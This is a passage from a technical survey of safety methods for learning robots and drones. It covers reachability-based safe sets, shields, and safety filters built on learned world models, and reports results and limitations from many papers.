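Suppose full thrust at 1 m slowed the drone's descent by 4.5 m/s², and the effect of a given thrust changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre. At 0.6 m, full thrust must slow the descent by at least 3.7 m/s². A second entry, from 0.8 m, records a weaker thrust that slowed the descent by 3.8 m/s². That entry guarantees only 3.4 m/s² at 0.6 m, so the program uses the first entry, even though the second is closer. Choi and colleagues prove that if L is valid, the safe set computed this way lies inside the true one.

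The method was tested on a simulation of the XV-15, an aircraft with rotors that tilt forward as it changes from hovering to cruising. The aircraft had to keep its flight path within 15° of horizontal and stay above a minimum speed. The program started with a small safe set, where a known controller could keep the aircraft within these limits. It then repeatedly flew one-second tests inside the current set and used the data to enlarge it. After 20 rounds, the set covered 51.6% of the volume of the true safe set, and no test had broken the limits.

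The limits on how fast the dynamics could change came from flight data in the same publication that supplied the simulated aircraft. Designers of a new aircraft would have no such data.

### A Gaussian process in place of the slope limit

*Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the Lipschitz constant. It uses a Gaussian process, which gives an estimate and an error range for every combination of state and action. For each action, the program takes the worst rate of change within β standard deviations of the estimate, then chooses the action whose worst case is best. If β is large enough for the error ranges to contain the true dynamics everywhere, the computed safe set lies inside the true one.

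The paper gives two ways to set β for a given risk Δ that the ranges fail somewhere. The sampling method draws 1,000 functions from the Gaussian process fitted to the data. For each function, it records the largest distance from the estimate at any point on the computation grid, measured in standard deviations. For a risk of 1%, β is the 10th largest of these 1,000 distances. The guarantee covers only the grid points.

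The analytic method takes the average of the largest distances and adds √(2 ln(1/Δ)), which is about 3.03 for a risk of 1%. Its guarantee also covers all states and actions between grid points. The larger β makes the safe set smaller.

Oh and colleagues first tested both on an artificial system drawn from the same Gaussian process that the method assumes. With 100 noise-free observations, they recovered the following shares of the true safe set:

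| Permitted risk | Sampling method | Analytic method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.8% | 69.8% |
| 10% | 74.6% | 63.0% |
| 1% | 70.9% | 54.5% |
| 0.1% | 68.3% | 48.7% |

The method of Choi and colleagues recovered 51.3% from the same data, using a Lipschitz constant computed from the true dynamics. At a risk of 1%, covering the space between the grid points thus reduces the share recovered by about 16 percentage points. At 0.1%, the analytic method recovers less than the older method.

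These figures come from a single system, which the team picked from three random draws because its safe set made the clearest picture. More importantly, the system counted as unsafe when its first coordinate was beyond ±1, and the team spread the observations evenly between −2 and 2, so about half of them came from inside the unsafe set. The test shows how well the method uses data, but an engineer who can't enter the unsafe set couldn't collect about half of these observations.

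A second test used a random polynomial system that did not come from the assumed Gaussian process, so the prior was wrong, or *misspecified*. With 50 observations, a permitted risk of 10% and the sampling method, the share of the true safe set recovered depended heavily on the kernel. A very smooth kernel recovered 92.4%, the same kernel with a linear part added recovered 91.9%, and a rougher one recovered 57.0%. The older method recovered 11.4%. All the recovered sets lay inside the true safe set.

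For the rougher kernel, the bound held only narrowly at the points the team checked, where the true dynamics were up to 4.30 standard deviations from the estimate and β was 4.44. The team checked 10,000 randomly chosen combinations of state and action out of 100 million on the grid, but the theorem requires the bound to hold for all of them. The polynomials were also a mild kind of misspecification, because they change smoothly and the observations covered the whole region in which the system had to stay. The team did not test dynamics that change sharply in a place with no data, as they do in Model B.

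This guarantee, like those of Tokmak and colleagues, depends on the prior. At a permitted risk of 1%, the computed set would be safe for at least 99% of functions drawn from the Gaussian process after it is fitted to the data.

### The cost of the grid

All these calculations use a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, the drone's height and speed need 2,500 points. A state with four variables needs about 6 million, and one with ten needs almost 10¹⁷. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports that engineers have used grid methods in practice on systems with at most six variables. The XV-15 simulation had only three, and each round of safe-set expansion still took about 40 minutes on a fast graphics processor.

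When a drone's disturbance bound turns out to be wrong, the drone needs a new safe set quickly, so slow computation matters for safety. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Herbert, Choi and colleagues, 2021) combines three ways to save time on a ten-variable quadrotor model. The first is to split the model into two four-variable parts and one two-variable part. This split is exact because the model describes only flight close to hovering, where the parts do not affect one another. With the split alone, updating the safe set took 3.1 hours on a laptop. Starting the calculation from the previous V instead of from l cut this to 22 minutes, and solving the problem on a coarse grid first cut it to about 2 minutes. Earlier work had proved that starting from the previous V gives either the exact answer or a more cautious one.

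While the computer calculates the update, the drone retreats to a smaller region bounded by a level set on which the old bound still holds, applying Corollary 2. In a simulation of the two-variable quadrotor, the team switched on a wind near the floor, and the measured disturbance left the bound. The quadrotor retreated upwards and gathered data. The new bound reflected that the wind was pushing it away from the floor, so the new safe set allowed it to come down again. The update had corrected a false-danger error. Updating the safe set took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds for a calculation from scratch, but collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process took most of the waiting time. For the ten-variable quadrotor, updates during the simulation took 3.3 minutes on average.

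Other researchers replace the grid with a neural network that approximates V or the safe policy. Derajić gives the amount of computation the grid needs as the reason. Among the learned versions that Ganai and colleagues list, the largest handles 112 variables but assumes there is no disturbance. The methods in their comparison that plan for a worst-case disturbance handle at most ten. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, train a network to produce a new safe set whenever the obstacles change and add a statistical check of the result. In simulation, the network updates the safe set fast enough for a moving robot. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets up the same game in a learned world model.

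Checking only the robot's current state takes less computation. *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* (Shih, Meier and Rai) trains a safe policy in advance for many possible values of an unknown quantity, such as the mass at the end of a robot arm. During operation, the program simulates this policy from the current state for every value that still fits the data and takes the smallest safety margin. If that margin is too small, the safe policy takes over. Each check took 0.10 to 0.25 seconds for systems with four to eight variables.

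The guarantee holds only if the true value is among those the program simulates, and only for the length of the simulated run. In 200 simulated trials from difficult starting positions, a quadrotor with eight variables avoided the obstacle 95% of the time, compared with 85% for a safe set based on a fixed guess of the mass. An arm with three joints did much worse, avoiding the obstacle in 39.5% of the trials when the mass was most uncertain, compared with 27.5% for the fixed guess. The team added noise that the method did not account for, and both approaches relied on a learned safe policy, which is harder to train for a more complicated machine.

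## Shields that block actions predicted to be dangerous

A shield is a safety filter that uses a table of which actions are acceptable in each situation. Engineers can work out this table in advance if they can describe the system with a finite list of situations, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi safety filters work with continuous quantities such as height and speed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from software verification for systems that learn by trial and error.

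### From a rule to a table of allowed actions

One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A program learns when to open and close the inlet valve so as to use as little energy as possible. Building the shield takes four steps.

1. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must hold over time. For example, G(level < 100) means that the level stays below 100 litres at every step. The tank must also never run dry, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
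2. They write an abstract model of everything the tank might do. Up to 1 litre flows out per second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in while the valve is open.
3. A computer combines the rule and the model into a game with 602 states. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the controller plays against an imaginary opponent, which here chooses the flows, and the computer finds the safe set.
4. The table allows an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the safe set.

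The finished shield stops the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100.

A shield can give the learner a list of allowed actions, or it can wait for the learner's choice and replace it if necessary. In a simulated driving task, an unshielded learner still crashed into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed. The team also tried two grid worlds where the abstract model was exact, so these trials could not show what happens when the model is wrong.

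### A slippery ledge beside a pit

The water-tank shield ignores how likely each flow is. Shields of this kind block any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely, and in some settings that rules out almost every action. Probabilistic shields block an action only if its risk is too high. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tested shields that looked 10 steps ahead in the arcade game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse.

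Suppose a robot has to get from square 1 to square 5 of a grid. Both are solid floor, but squares 2, 3 and 4 form a ledge beside a pit. Each time the robot steps onto a ledge square, it slips into the pit with probability p. A longer route from square 1 is always safe. The robot must move at every step, and the shield allows a move if the chance of ever falling is at most 10%, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterwards.

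Stepping onto square 2 has a risk of p, because the robot can then go straight back to solid floor. Square 3 has ledge on both sides, so the robot needs a second ledge step to leave it, which makes the risk of stepping onto it p + (1 − p)p.

| Move | Risk if p = 5% | Risk if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Square 1 to the long route | 0%, allowed | 0%, allowed |
| Square 1 to 2 | 5%, allowed | 20%, blocked |
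| Square 2 back to 1 | 0%, allowed | 0%, allowed |
| Square 2 to 3 | 9.75%, allowed | 36%, blocked |
| Square 3 to 2 or 4 | 5%, allowed | 20%, over the limit |
| Square 4 to 5 | 0%, allowed | 0%, allowed |

The robot may cross the ledge when p is 5%, but it has to take the long route when p is 20%. If someone placed it on square 3, both of its moves would be over the limit, so the shield needs a fallback rule, such as allowing the least risky move.

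If the engineers enter 5% and the true figure is 20%, the robot falls on 49% of its crossings. If they make the opposite mistake, it always takes the long route.

### Small risks that add up

Even if the 5% risk per ledge step is correct, a crossing takes three such steps, so the robot falls on about 14% of its attempts. This is above the 10% limit, although every step passed the test. The shield's test covers only the risk ahead, not the risks the robot has already taken. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee a limit on the overall risk.

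They also prove that no shield can both guarantee such a limit and allow every acceptable policy. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into one of two rooms, each with a lever that destroys it, and the permitted risk is 50%. Pulling the lever only in the left room is an acceptable policy, and so is pulling it only in the right room. A shield that allows both levers would also allow a policy of pulling the lever in whichever room the robot enters, which destroys it every time. The shield must therefore block at least one lever, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

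*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk budget to enforce the overall limit. On the ledge, if p is 5% and the budget is 10%, the robot has about 5.3% left after a successful step onto square 2, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. Going on to square 3 has a risk of 9.75%, more than the robot has left. The shield therefore lets it continue with a probability of at most 54% and otherwise sends it back. At that maximum, the overall risk is exactly 10%.

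### What engineers must know about the danger

A shield only has to avoid danger, so the depth of the pit makes no difference to the table. The model of states outside the danger can also be crude. The water-tank model, for example, gives only a range for each flow. If the real flows never reach the ends of those ranges, the shield is just more cautious than necessary.

The model must include every transition that could lead to a violation. Suppose it omits a pressure surge that can push 3 litres per second into the tank. The shield lets the learner open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the tank has overflowed. In the original construction, a flow outside the model also counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that match the model. The shield then allows every action after the first surge. Engineers would do better to treat such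 a flow as an alarm.

Alshiekh and colleagues concede that their method needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They argue that this is unavoidable when the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

Collecting samples cannot fully replace this knowledge. If a trapdoor opens on one step in a thousand, a robot has a 37% chance of taking a thousand steps without seeing it open. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can avoid this problem by assuming, as Roderick and colleagues do, that every possible outcome has a known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, about 300 steps without a trapdoor opening rule one out with 95% confidence, but a trapdoor that opens less often than that violates the assumption.

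### Shields that learn the probabilities

When engineers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, they can estimate a range for each probability and plan for the worst values in it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used this method to build shields in three simulated environments, with 10 to 20,000 samples for every combination of state and action. Their shields met the required safety level, while shields built from single best estimates often missed it when there were few or a moderate number of samples. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, too few samples made the ranges so wide that the team could not build a shield. They measured safety on only 15 episodes per setting, averaged over three training runs. They took the samples from a simulator, where trying a fatal action does no harm.

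In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities during training. Engineers specify which transitions are possible, and the program counts how often each one occurs. Every 1,000 episodes, it updates the range for each probability and recomputes the shield. If the range for an action's risk is 10% to 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it.

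The team repeated each experiment 100 times, usually with a cautious shield and a limit of 5%. In one task, the learner earned rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that could drag it in. An unshielded learner, which was merely penalized for crashing, learned a policy that was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes, compared with about 4% with the adaptive shield and 4.5% with a shield computed from the true probabilities. However, the learner's average reward was 8.3 with the adaptive shield and 19.9 with the shield computed from the true probabilities.

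In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in about 8% of episodes, above the limit. The other aircraft moved at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn, and the shield mostly had to use its fallback rule. Safety also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In a third task, the learner chose between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the learner took the risky road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

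Counting transitions works only if the probabilities stay the same. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) deals with robots that may face changes in friction, mass or gravity between episodes. Its shield represents the dynamics as a weighted sum of functions learned in advance and uses recent movements to set the weights. Before a risky move, it predicts where several candidate actions would lead, subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors from the predicted distance to obstacles, and rejects actions that would bring the robot too close. It usually looks only one or two steps ahead, which may be too few for a robot that takes longer to stop.

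Kwon and colleagues varied the hidden parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 during training, then tested values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5, with more obstacles. Combined with a training method that discourages unsafe actions, the shield kept violations low and rewards high across four simulated tasks, even though the competing methods were given the true parameter values. The full safety check ran on about 7% to 29% of steps. The program first had to learn its functions from 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and Kwon and colleagues warn of "false confidence" if these data cover extreme dynamics poorly.

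### VELM: equations learned from data

If the dynamics are unknown and continuous, engineers can't learn them just by counting transitions. Wang and Zhu's *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* presents VELM, a program that searches for equations to describe the data, built from basic arithmetic, sines and cosines. VELM uses the largest prediction error in the data as an error band around every prediction.

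VELM trains a neural network controller inside this learned model. Because neural networks are hard to verify, VELM also fits a much simpler controller that imitates the network, and adjusts this simple controller until a reachability analysis proves it safe for the whole task. The analysis calculates every state that the simple controller could reach, given the error band. The shield lets the neural network act as long as all predicted next states are among these verified states. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. When a real observation falls outside the error band, VELM fits new equations.

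If the real next state falls outside the error band with a probability below 0.1% at each step, VELM guarantees only about an 82% chance of staying safe for 200 steps. Like the disturbance bound that Fisac and colleagues learned, the band comes from places the system has already visited, so VELM could verify a descent that ends in a crash under Model B.

Wang and Zhu tested VELM on ten simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. VELM took 99.7% fewer unsafe steps than SPICE, an earlier method whose shield uses a neural network model to predict only a few steps ahead. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, VELM's shield intervened on 12% of steps, compared with 81% for SPICE's. VELM generally earned about as much reward as a learner without safety rules, except on a model of a molecular network, where its shield intervened on 49% of steps.

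Almost all the remaining violations came from the first controller, which acts at random and has no shield because VELM has no data yet. After that, violations were close to zero, but a real drone might not survive the first stage. The tasks also suited the method, since physical simulators typically run on the kind of simple equations that VELM searches for. Such equations may not describe turbulent air near a floor.

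### Penalising imagined failures

Instead of blocking dangerous actions, designers can make them unattractive. Thomas, Luo and Ma, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2021), train a policy partly on short simulated futures from a learned model. If an imagined future reaches an unsafe state, it stays there and receives a reward of −C at every later step. For deterministic systems, they prove that the best policy always avoids danger if

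C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

Here r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step, and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of a reward for each step of delay. H is the largest number of steps that can pass between failure becoming inevitable and failure occurring. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.99, C must be greater than about 0.11 if H is 10, and greater than about 151 if H is 500. The penalty C must grow with H because discounting gives later failures less weight.

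This result requires perfect knowledge of the dynamics. The version for learned models requires each prediction to be a set of next states that includes the true one. Far from the data, this set would have to be so large that the theorem may not certify any action as safe. In practice, the team trained several neural networks and averaged over their predictions, because planning for the worst prediction worked less well and probably hampered exploration. In four simulated tasks with walking and running robots, their method still had some violations, but far fewer than methods without a learned model. A larger C reduced violations further and slowed learning.

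When outcomes are random, a planner may still choose a dangerous action if the likely reward outweighs a finite penalty. Suppose that, compared with taking the long route, crossing the ledge successfully gains 60 points and falling loses 50. With a predicted 20% chance of falling, crossing gains 38 points on average, so a planner that only maximises its score will cross. A shield that blocks any action with more than a 10% predicted chance of falling will prevent the crossing, whatever the reward. A shield also takes effect as soon as engineers switch it on, whereas a penalty works only after training has changed the policy.

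### The data a shield prevents

If the engineers set p at 20%, the robot never steps onto the ledge, so a false-danger error there would go uncorrected. The shield's log records how often the learner proposed a forbidden move, but not how many of those moves would have ended in the pit. The learner trained by Thomas and colleagues still fails occasionally, and its model learns from those failures.

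Brorholt and colleagues' cautious shield could not distinguish actions known to be risky from actions it had too little data on. When they let the learner explore only allowed actions, it eventually stopped trying new ones once the shield had found an acceptable route, and so it missed better routes in two of the five tasks. They therefore let the learner ignore the shield on 5% of steps and choose at random from all actions. These steps supply the missing data by taking risks that the shield would otherwise prevent.

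On the ledge, the robot would have to take at least 29 steps without falling to show with 95% confidence that p is no more than 10%. If p is really 5%, the robot has a 77% chance of falling at least once during those 29 steps.

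## What world models trained on camera images predict about unseen hazards

A shield needs a list of situations, and reachability analysis needs a state of a few numbers. A robot arm pulling a block out of a wooden tower gets camera images instead, and nobody can write exact equations for how the tower will topple. Engineers can train a neural network on recorded images and actions to predict what happens next, then compute a safety value from its predictions. The resulting *latent safety filter* works on tasks that earlier methods can't handle, but it depends on predictions about failures that may barely appear in the recordings.

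### From images to a safety value

The world model used by Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, has three learned parts:

- An encoder compresses the camera image, together with a summary of earlier images and actions, into a *latent state* z. In their simplest task, an image made up of 49,152 numbers becomes a latent state of 544 numbers.
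- A dynamics model works on latent states instead of physical ones. Feeding each prediction back in produces an imagined future without any new images.
- A classifier, trained on recordings in which someone has labelled the failures, gives each latent state a margin ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.

Reinforcement learning then uses imagined futures of at most 20 or 30 steps to find a safety value V(z) and a fallback policy. As in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, V is the worst future margin if the robot acts as safely as it can. But this version has no disturbance bound, and every next state comes from the world model. The filter switches to the fallback policy when V is too low at the predicted next latent state.

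### Imagined escapes

Seo and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with a simulated car that must avoid two areas. The training images never show the car entering one of them. When the world model predicts the outcome of actions that would take the car into that area, the car in the prediction suddenly jumps to a safe place. The predicted images look normal, but the car could not move like that. Because the predicted future ends safely, V is high and the filter approves the actions. This false-safe error arises because the model tends to turn unfamiliar situations into familiar ones.

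*MiraBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot world models, includes a similar case in which a robot tried to lift a milk carton and failed. Given the same actions, the world model generated a successful lift.

To measure how often world models predict success for actions that fail, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered the actions in successful robot demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early. They ran the altered actions in a simulator to confirm which ones failed. On one group of tasks, a publicly released world model rated 79% of 484 confirmed failures as likely successes. On another group, it predicted failure for almost everything, including nearly all the successes. On both groups, it distinguished successes from failures about as well as chance.

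Xu and colleagues suggest that if the training data contain only one action for each situation, a model can fit the data perfectly without learning what a different action would have done.

### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks to the world model. Each network starts from different random weights and learns to predict a probability distribution for the next latent state. UNISafe then calculates

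u = (entropy of the averaged distribution) − (average entropy of the separate distributions),

where entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes, perhaps because a block really can fall either way, u is zero. If each network confidently predicts a different outcome, u is large. This makes u an estimate of epistemic uncertainty rather than of randomness in the world.

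UNISafe treats every transition with u above a threshold ε as a failure. It replaces the margin ℓ(z) with the smaller of ℓ(z) and κ(ε − u), where κ is a positive constant, and learns V as before. The fallback policy therefore learns to avoid both known failures and actions whose results the ensemble cannot predict. If even the fallback action has u above ε, the robot can stop and ask for help.

The threshold ε comes from conformal prediction. For a robot playing the block-stacking game Jenga, the team set aside 30 recorded runs. They found the 90th percentile of the u scores in each run, then set ε to the 28th smallest of those 30 values. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the recordings, there is at least a 90% chance that at least 90% of its steps will have u scores at or below ε.

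This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations. It does not determine how many dangerous, unfamiliar transitions will exceed ε, because the calibration data contain no transitions labelled as unfamiliar.

### Tests with a car, blocks and a Jenga tower

In one test with the simulated car, UNISafe was trained on 1,000 safe runs that never entered the failure region. It still correctly classified 95% of the unsafe states and 93% of the safe ones. The result depended heavily on the threshold ε. Raising ε by 0.3 made the filter classify more than half of the unsafe states as safe.

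Another test compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, the same kind of filter without the uncertainty penalty. The team started with 1,000 expert runs that avoided an obstacle and added different numbers of random runs, some of which hit it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, where 50% is chance. With no random runs, LatentSafe scored 50% and UNISafe 84%. With 50 random runs, they scored 84% and 93%, and with 500, both scored 97%. The uncertainty penalty helped most when the data contained few failures.

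The penalty can also cause false-danger errors. Driving out of the mapped area was a safe way to avoid the obstacle, but the model had little data there. The team therefore used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside the area. A robot with only a camera would not have this information.

In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Across 1,000 starting positions, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with LatentSafe and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe overrode about 38% of the actions, compared with 7% for LatentSafe, and the arm ran out of time in 8% of trials instead of 1%.

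For the Jenga robot, the team trained the world model on 720 real runs, 90 of which were failures. They then replayed the commands from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed and let each filter intervene. The tower fell in 82% of the replays with LatentSafe and 8% with UNISafe. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty penalty helps on a real robot. But the block layout was always roughly the same, and the training data included tower collapses, so the test does not show how UNISafe would handle a new kind of failure.

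### When the ensemble agrees and is wrong

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing wherever the world model is badly wrong, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated this using 1,500 training runs of a simulated car over ordinary ground. Cao and Bansal then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement score was about the same inside and outside the zone, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

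In the test by Seo and colleagues, the car had never visited the failure region, so states there looked unfamiliar. In the slippery zone, the car's position and action probably looked like ones in the training data, and only the outcome was different. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal that a situation is new, but not that a familiar-looking one now has a different result. For example, an ensemble might detect that a drone is flying lower than ever before, but not that someone has switched on a fan at a height where the drone has often flown.

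Long predictions cause another problem. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained image-based world models on four simulated tasks and compared 50-step predictions with the simulator. When a prediction started from an unfamiliar state, disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the error in the predicted body position kept growing. The predicted path had drifted towards states common in training. The models also tended to predict higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator.

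UNISafe can still work despite this drift. V depends on the worst moment of an imagined future, so one sharp rise in disagreement during an impossible jump is enough to mark the path as unsafe. A gradual drift is more dangerous, because disagreement may stay below the threshold at every step. Berger and colleagues chose their unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so their experiment could not measure how often an ensemble is confidently wrong from the start.

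Two papers analyze a legged robot's world model, which uses body sensors instead of a camera. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports that predictions with more ensemble disagreement tended to have larger errors, even among predictions equally far ahead, but the disagreement was far too small for the size of those errors. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), the squared error after a single step was 174 times what the disagreement implied, partly because the ensemble members shared 89% of their parameters. Five separately trained models were twice as well calibrated over 100 steps, but they were still much too confident.

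A method such as UNISafe calibrates its threshold from observed scores, so the ranking of the scores matters more than their scale. A method that turns disagreement directly into a disturbance bound also needs the scale to be right.

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026), disagreement ranked errors well near the training data but less reliably further away. Vakalis also found that a model can represent the present correctly and still mispredict what an action will do. For a simulated running robot, three versions of one world model encoded the current speed, but their predictions of how different actions would change it five steps later were worse than predicting no effect.

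The best evidence for uncertainty signals comes from Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They trained a world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its unrealistic predictions were concentrated where data were scarce. They tested three warning signals, including how much a prediction changed when the model generated it again from different random noise. On 9,000 new sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with prediction quality, where 1 means the orderings match perfectly.

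The sequences came from tasks the model had trained on, so this result is better evidence about thinly covered parts of known tasks than about new hazards. Hansen and Wang also used one of the signals to choose where to collect more data, which improved the model on new tasks. This is a good way to fix errors in a simulator, but it could send a real robot straight towards a danger that the model predicts poorly.

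### Caution based on observed errors

Cao and Bansal measure the world model's recent prediction errors instead of disagreement. At every step, their filter computes the error e, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted, ẑ, and the latent state z that the encoder computes from the new image. The filter then draws a ball around the next predicted state, with a radius based on past errors, and uses the lowest V it can find inside the ball. The ball is small and the filter changes little when the model has been accurate, but after large errors the ball grows and the fallback policy takes over earlier.

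An online form of conformal prediction sets the radius. The user chooses α, the target share of steps on which the error may exceed the radius (a miss). The team used α = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05. With these settings, each miss lowers a running parameter by 0.04, which tends to enlarge the next ball, and each hit raises it by 0.01, which lets the ball shrink. Calibration runs also provide a maximum radius, because a very large ball would include latent states that match no possible scene.

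The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone. The filter became more cautious and steered the car away from the obstacle.

The guarantee concerns the errors, not the car's safety. For a run of T steps, it states that

share of steps with e above the radius ≤ α + α_traj + (max(α, 1 − α) + λ)/(Tλ)

with probability at least 1 − α_cal. Here λ is the step size, and α_traj and α_cal are the tolerances used to calibrate the maximum radius. With the settings from the team's simulated arm, the limit for a 100-step run is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.17, or 47% of steps, with a probability of 95%. On the real robot, the tolerances were looser. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is about 56%, with a probability of only 75%.

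These are upper limits, and the actual shares may be much lower. But the guarantee would hold even if every miss came just before a collision. Even when the true latent state is inside the ball, the value V assigned to it comes from imagined futures and may be wrong. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter's own interventions can violate this assumption.

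In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The team replayed successful and failed runs with four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe and the new filter still worked well, while the other two mostly failed. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, about two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters rescued half as many runs as the new one. UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed in the example the team examined, probably because the delayed images still looked familiar.

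In simulation, an arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase. When the team introduced mismatches between the world model and the observations, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often kept the arm from finishing the task. The new filter had more failures but let the arm complete more runs successfully.

The filter can measure prediction error only in places the robot has already been, so the warning can come too late, as with the local test on Fisac and colleagues' drone. The error is also the difference between two latent states, so it can't reveal a hazard that the encoder has left out of both.

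### When safe and unsafe scenes look alike

An encoder has to discard most of the image, and what it discards depends on its training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in which actions are safe. If the encoder gives both histories the same latent state, a filter that uses only that state must either approve an action where it is dangerous or refuse it where it is safe.

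Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. They group recorded transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Suppose three cells contain 100 safe transitions in total. The first has 60 safe transitions and no unsafe ones, the second has 30 safe and 1 unsafe, and the third has 10 safe and 19 unsafe. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse the second and third cells to block every unsafe transition. It therefore refuses 40 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 40%. The general proof uses the same count to show that no filter of this kind can block every unsafe transition and refuse fewer safe ones.

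The team compared three designs in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block. The block's position changed from run to run, and only the camera images showed it. In the first design, the filter used the planner's latent state, which the world model had learned without safety labels. The second added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. For each design, the team trained a classifier that could make different decisions within a cell, and calibrated it to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

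They also made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other.

| Latent state | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block was the cause | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% | 39% |
| Trained with safety labels added | 94–96% | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% | 32% |
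| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

The planner's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block, although the block was visible in the images. As a result, the planner's filter accepted about 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The filter still met the 2% target overall because most unsafe actions involved the walls, so an engineer who checked only the overall rate would have missed the problem.

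Without any filter, the ball also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all runs ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced collisions to about 7%. The other two designs had fewer, probably in part because they stopped the ball so often. The overlap depends on the number of cells, though the separate encoder had the lowest at every setting the team tried. All results come from one maze and one world model.

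The 2% target is a limit on missed hazards, which UNISafe's calibration does not provide. Setting this limit requires at least 49 examples of actual hazards, and the team used 598. These were easy to collect because crashing a simulated ball does no damage. The limit applies only to hazards like those in the calibration data. If the labels never include a certain kind of danger, a separate safety encoder may discard the details that would reveal it.

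### Training on real failures

Xu and colleagues tried to correct the world model itself by continuing its training on the altered demonstrations, both those that failed and those that still succeeded. On the first group of tasks, the share of failures it rated as likely successes fell from 80% to between 30% and 43% across four training runs. With a real robot arm moving a cup, a similar measure fell from 90% to 33%.

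Part of this improvement came from the model predicting failure more often in general. In the main simulated comparison, the share of successful actions that it wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. But the model also got better at distinguishing successes from failures. Given a random success and a random failure, it rated the success higher about 74% of the time, up from 50%.

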